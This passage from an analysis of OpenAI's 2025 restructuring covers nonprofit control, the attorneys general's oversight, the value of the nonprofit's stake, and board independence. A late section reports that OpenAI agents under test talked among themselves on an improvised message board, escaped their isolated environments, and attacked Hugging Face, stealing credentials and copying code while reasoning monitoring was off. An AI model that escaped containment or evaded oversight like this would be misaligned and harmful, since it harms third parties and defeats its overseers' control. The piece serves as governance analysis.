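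He had also asked for powers at least equal to those in the LLC agreement, including the power to dismiss executives, but did not get them. The nonprofit no longer manages the business directly, and neither agreement gives it the right to dismiss the chief executive. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk. Schizer found that under bylaws from October 2025, dismissing the chief executive requires a two-thirds majority of the PBC's non-employee directors. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board could do so. The PBC had seven such directors when the deal closed, so dismissing Altman would take five votes and any three directors could block it. The nonprofit could replace those three, but it would have to do so before Altman could be dismissed.

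### What the attorneys general can see and do

Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit board's committees must be available twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move out of California. The notice period begins only once Bonta's office has all the material facts, and the office can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

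This gives Bonta advance warning but not a veto. If he disliked a proposed change, he would have three weeks to persuade the nonprofit or go to court. Whitmer regarded the meetings as "a floor, not a ceiling", since OpenAI would find it hard to refuse a request for more. The PBC must also publish a report on its mission every year, whereas Delaware law only requires PBCs to report to shareholders every other year.

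The attorneys general keep the enforcement role that Whitmer preferred to leave with them, though over a narrower range of decisions. He also thought the mission-only clause would improve the chances of a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue directors on the company's behalf. But bringing one would be difficult, because shareholders need to own 2% of a private PBC to sue, which at OpenAI's valuation meant about $10 billion of stock. If OpenAI listed its shares, $2 million of stock would be enough.

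The Charter survived in a weaker form than Whitmer had asked for. The PBC must publish it as the principles it will use to carry out the mission, which a lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times was "one of the key concessions". 80,000 Hours's episode summary calls the stop-and-assist commitment "binding". Not For Private Gain is more cautious, because the commitment is not in the certificate, where it would have to be to bind the PBC legally. The attorneys general can still hold OpenAI to the Charter through their agreements, which Whitmer said was more than he had expected.

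He also welcomed the requirement that most PBC directors be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, or have any relationship that "could compromise their judgment", but the PBC's board decides who qualifies.

### The 26% stake and the lost profit caps

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the nonprofit might get about $30 billion of the PBC. That was 19% of OpenAI's valuation at the time, $157 billion, or 9% of the $340 billion at which it was trying to raise money. The nonprofit ended up with 26%, worth about $130 billion. OpenAI's higher valuation, to which Obsolete attributes the larger sum, explains only part of the increase. At the new valuation of $500 billion, a stake of 9 to 19% would have been worth between $44 billion and $96 billion. The remaining $34 billion or more came from the nonprofit getting a larger percentage.

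In return, the nonprofit gave up its right to all profits above investors' caps. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was reasonably happy with the terms on control but put the nonprofit's financial loss at more than $250 billion. He cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the caps would have limited investors to about $272 billion in total.

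By that figure, if OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received roughly $728 billion under the caps, compared with $260 billion as a 26% shareholder. The two arrangements would give it the same amount if the total payout were about $368 billion. Below that, the nonprofit does better with ordinary shares, because under the caps investors would have taken most or all of the money. Mowshowitz thinks Levine's estimate was too low, and OpenAI has also raised more money since. Both points raise the break-even payout, which would double if the investors' maximum doubled. The nonprofit therefore gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI were enormously successful, in exchange for much more if OpenAI is moderately successful.

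The warrant gives the nonprofit back some of that claim. On its web page *Our structure*, OpenAI promises the nonprofit "significant additional equity" if the PBC's share price increases "greater than tenfold after 15 years". Ten times the October valuation is $5 trillion. The news site The Information reported that the warrant could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars at that valuation. The nonprofit's 26% would be worth $1.3 trillion if new shares had not diluted it. Even with the warrant, that is less than half of the $4.7 trillion the nonprofit would have kept under the caps, by Levine's figure.

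OpenAI has not published the size of the warrant or the caps as they stood in 2025, so outsiders cannot do this calculation properly. Whitmer said the warrant might be "a great approximation" of the old caps or "a total fig leaf". He was somewhat reassured that the nonprofit had its own bankers and that Jennings had made her consent conditional on her advisers finding the terms fair. In May he had asked for a proper estimate of what the caps were worth. Professionals did examine the terms, but the public never saw their work.

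His coalition also worried that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed to caution, since it pays only if OpenAI's value rises fast enough. This incentive depends on how one reads OpenAI's wording. If the value is tested only at the end of the 15 years, the nonprofit gains nothing by reaching the target early.

Whitmer was more positive about the $25 billion for philanthropy. Half of its stated purpose is technical solutions to AI resilience, which is much closer to the mission than the general good causes in the December plan. He would also have liked the nonprofit to receive a share of the PBC's revenue, so that it could make grants without selling stock.

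### AGI and Microsoft

Whitmer had wanted the new structure to recreate the nonprofit's claim to AGI as far as possible, but the October terms recreate none of it. The PBC can sell AGI like any other product. The committee can still block the release of an AGI system it considers unsafe. If the system is safe, the nonprofit has no special right to decide who uses it or profits from it.

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products no longer end when OpenAI reaches AGI. They last until 2032 and cover any AGI built before then. Microsoft may also develop AGI independently. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its rights to OpenAI's consumer hardware and its position as exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's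 cloud services.

Whitmer found it hard to see how OpenAI could ensure that AGI benefits everyone while licensing it to Microsoft, which OpenAI does not control. The wording of the California agreement supports his concern, because the committee oversees OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates", and Microsoft is not one of them.

His coalition called the change "a poignant loss", though it conceded that reserving AGI for the nonprofit would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's hopes of listing on the stock market. Wiblin was less sure how much it mattered. If AI spreads gradually through the economy, he said, people will benefit mainly by using the products, and there may be no single moment when the nonprofit would need to step in. The loss is far more serious if AGI arrives suddenly and gives its owner enormous wealth and power. Whitmer thought a sudden arrival was likely enough that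 the loss "stings".

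## Whitmer's November 2025 verdict and what has happened since

### Three baselines

Whitmer thought the deal was far better than the December 2024 plan, but debatable as an improvement on the structure it replaced. He told 80,000 Hours that it was "in some sense a catastrophe" compared with what OpenAI set out to be in 2015.

Comparing the deal with the December proposal makes it look better than it is. Whitmer, wearing what he called his "really cynical hat", suggested that OpenAI might have made an extreme opening offer so that its critics would later celebrate a compromise, though he said he didn't know this to be true.

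Comparing the new structure with the old one is harder. Wiblin read out a listener's argument that the nonprofit's control had been complete on paper but "a fiction everyone had stopped pretending to believe", because OpenAI had behaved like an ordinary technology company for years. The listener thought directors might take the new powers more seriously, even though they were narrower, because OpenAI had agreed to them deliberately and two attorneys general were watching.

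Whitmer thought this was reasonable. He said that a year earlier it had been unclear whether the attorneys general were treating OpenAI as a charity they had to regulate, and that now they clearly were. The joint statement from Not For Private Gain also suggests that the attorneys general might now oversee OpenAI more actively in practice, though over fewer decisions.

Wiblin then made a case for giving up the nonprofit's claim to AGI. If the committee made OpenAI safer than its rivals, the world would benefit from OpenAI staying at the frontier. Staying there would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors might not provide it if a charity would own the most valuable product. Whitmer replied that OpenAI hadn't seemed to have much trouble attracting money or talent under the old structure, though he lacked the data to be sure.

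SoftBank insisted on a restructuring, so at least one large investor cared about the structure. But OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 while the conditions set by the attorneys general were in force, so those conditions did not deter investors. Investors might have accepted stronger ones. They might also have guessed, as Wiblin suspected, that the committee would be ineffective.

Whitmer's personal view was harsher than his coalition's. He would have preferred that OpenAI be forced to be what it was founded to be, though he stressed that he was not speaking for Hedley or Encode AI. The mission does not require OpenAI to build AGI first, so he did not accept that staying in the race justified the concessions. He acknowledged that the original vision might have been naive.

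In its statement, the coalition calls the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December plan but "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's mission. It concludes that OpenAI can still ensure AGI is built safely in most respects, but has lost some of the guardrails that kept it from straying from that mission.

Public Citizen went further, calling the restructuring "impermissible" on the day it closed. It regarded the nonprofit's control as illusory. If that is right, the deal is hardly better than the December plan. The best evidence for this view is the membership of the two boards.

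### The same people on both boards

When the deal closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, they largely deferred to Altman. The nonprofit's right to appoint and dismiss the PBC's directors therefore mostly gave these people power over their own seats.

Whitmer said that such overlap is common in groups of related companies and could even help, since directors who wanted to stop something would not have to persuade a separate board. But they would have to remember which organization they were acting for. Their duties are the same on safety and security but differ on other matters, where they might have to overrule, as nonprofit directors, a decision they had just made as company directors. Whitmer would have preferred about two shared directors and everyone else on only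 one board. The October terms instead require at least two nonprofit directors to be outside the PBC's board.

His coalition warned that if the shared directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, the power to hire and fire would be "effectively meaningless" as a protection for the mission. It would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times had reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to defend against a hostile takeover by Musk. This apparent concession to the charity may also have suited the company's leaders.

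Several directors also stood to gain or lose money through other businesses. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo's company Quora owns Poe, a major OpenAI customer. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres, and Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

Whitmer suspected that the attorneys general saw these as ordinary conflicts of interest, which directors can manage by disclosing them and sometimes abstaining. He did not think that was enough for a company like OpenAI. But commercial ties do not always determine how a director votes. Wiblin recalled that D'Angelo had apparently voted to remove Altman in 2023, and Poe was still selling access to OpenAI's models two years later.

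The Safety and Security Committee faces the same pressure in a more concentrated form, because its four part-time members might have to block a product worth billions of dollars while OpenAI's executives and Microsoft push for its release. Whitmer thought they were quite a good team and was glad that Altman no longer sat on the committee, but he said it would be "a big failure mode" to leave the whole job to four volunteers.

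### Who could enforce the terms

The attorneys general can sue over the October agreements most easily when a term is precise, such as a deadline. A suit over the nonprofit directors' duty to the mission would also cover failures the agreements do not address, but the attorneys general would need to know what the directors had considered. Whitmer's coalition therefore wanted the attorneys general to require that the committee's important decisions be recorded in writing when they were made.

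Shareholders need a 2% stake to bring a derivative suit, but they can pool their holdings to reach it. The value of that stake had risen from about $10 billion to about $17 billion by March 2026, when investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. The nonprofit and Microsoft each own far more than 2%, but most of the nonprofit's directors would be suing themselves, and Microsoft has little financial reason to demand more caution.

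Wiblin doubted that a judge could decide what is reasonable in AI safety, at least until something had gone badly wrong. Whitmer replied that courts regularly handle disputes over complicated technology, and that Delaware's Court of Chancery is unusually good at corporate governance. The mission-only clause should also help, because shareholders could argue that directors had considered profit in a safety decision, without having to prove that they gave it too much weight.

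Musk's lawsuit was another possible threat to the deal, and his lawyer had promised to continue it. Whitmer disliked having Musk as the public's champion. The case was at trial in federal court in California in May 2026, and Kolter and Taylor testified that month about how the nonprofit worked. That September, the restructuring was still in place, the nonprofit held its Class N shares, and OpenAI had not amended the PBC's certificate.

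### Five things to watch

In November 2025 the coalition named five signs of whether OpenAI was taking the new structure seriously:

- Directors keep their duties to the two organizations apart.
- The nonprofit appoints a second director from outside the PBC's board, with relevant expertise.
- It hires a qualified chief executive who is independent of the PBC.
- The committee gets staff and other resources.
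- OpenAI tells the public more.

In September 2026, Whitmer and four colleagues published an update through Not For Private Gain. They described the restructuring as "a major loss for the public" but thought the nonprofit's responsibility for safety was worth defending. They also checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments and found that it was keeping five. They presumed it was keeping another eight, often because nothing public suggested otherwise. They rated three as "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule, the provision of resources to the nonprofit, and the independent majority on the PBC's board. The update mentions no enforcement action by either attorney general, and nothing about their regular meetings with OpenAI is public.

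OpenAI had until 28 October 2026 to appoint the second director. In July it added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY as directors, but each joined both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September met the deadline. He joined the nonprofit's board and the Safety and Security Committee, but became only a non-voting observer on the PBC's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation. From 2017 to 2021, he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the US government on testing advanced models.

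Whitmer had said that a real expert on AI safety would be a good sign and a "shill" for Altman a bad one. Christiano is plainly an expert and has openly criticized the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. He put that risk at roughly 15% over three years. He also said that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge the company by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

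Christiano's arrival barely reduces the overlap between the two boards, since nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors still sit on both. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of those nine have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. If such ties ruled out independence, only three of the PBC's nine directors would be independent, and OpenAI would be breaking its promise of an independent majority. But the PBC's board decides for itself which directors are independent, and Altman is its only member who works for the company. In September, outsiders did not know whether the nonprofit's board had its own lawyers, let alone how the directors separated their duties on the two boards.

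The nonprofit still had no chief executive in early September. An undated list of news from the OpenAI Foundation includes five items posted after Christiano's appointment, and none announces a chief executive.

**Committee staff.** In March 2026, nearly five months after the deal, the nonprofit made its first full-time hires, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to lead its work on AI resilience and Jacob Trefethen to lead its work on health. It planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about half a percent of the value of its stake. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone had been hired to help oversee the PBC.

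Taylor's testimony suggests why. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit doesn't need to duplicate the PBC's research, but its committee has to judge that research, which is hard without any staff of its own.

**Disclosure.** In early September, OpenAI's first annual report on the mission was due soon but not yet published. OpenAI had also not released the 2024 resolution that sets out the committee's powers, the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or, as far as is publicly known, the terms of the warrant. The Charter was still on its website, but OpenAI had said little about how it would carry out the stop-and-assist commitment.

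### Two delayed releases and one escape

Kolter testified that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said nobody had resisted. This is evidence that the committee isn't purely decorative, but the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The committee existed before the October 2025 deal, and the delays may have come before it too, so they don't show that the deal made directors bolder.

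A more serious test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents OpenAI was training and testing broke out of their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the events from disclosures by OpenAI and others. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been using an improvised message board since 12 May. On 27 June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later.

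The agents then got out again. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. It later acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

The committee's best-known power, to block releases, would not have prevented any of this, because the models had not been released. The attack showed why the committee may also need the power to stop training or testing, and the agreements leave unclear whether it has that power.

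Outsiders also don't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly by the time Christiano joined, according to a TechCrunch report that InternetUA (2026) republished in Ukrainian.

Not For Private Gain cited the attack as a reason to doubt that OpenAI was following the mission-only rule. The attack is better evidence of poor oversight than of a breach of that rule, because nothing public shows that the PBC's directors weighed shareholders' interests here, or even that they knew about the tests.

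In August OpenAI paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, because it might have "critical" hacking abilities. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra in early September. TechCrunch reported that the committee has the final say on such releases, so it presumably allowed this one. At the start of September, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, still dated from April 2025. It did not specify safeguards for models with critical abilities or mention the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI had promised to update it.

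### A smaller stake and a stock market listing

The nonprofit's share of the company has probably shrunk. Not For Private Gain calculates that the nonprofit's stake fell from 26% to 22.3% if OpenAI issued new stock for all of the $122 billion it raised in March 2026. The smaller stake was worth about $190 billion, up from $130 billion in October 2025. But it would make it slightly easier for investors to remove a PBC director against the nonprofit's wishes. They would need about 86% of the remaining shares, down from about 90%.

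The nonprofit's stake could shrink further if it has to sell stock to fund the $25 billion it has promised for philanthropy, though Whitmer thought it might find ways to raise the money without selling. OpenAI has also reportedly proposed that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake. It has not said whether its own 5% would come from new shares or existing ones, which could include the nonprofit's.

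A stock market listing would be a bigger change. In August 2026 OpenAI's chief financial officer told employees that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. Whitmer and his colleagues want OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing. The nonprofit's vetoes and the 21-day notice rule give some protection. A listing would also make derivative suits much easier to bring, because the ownership threshold would fall.
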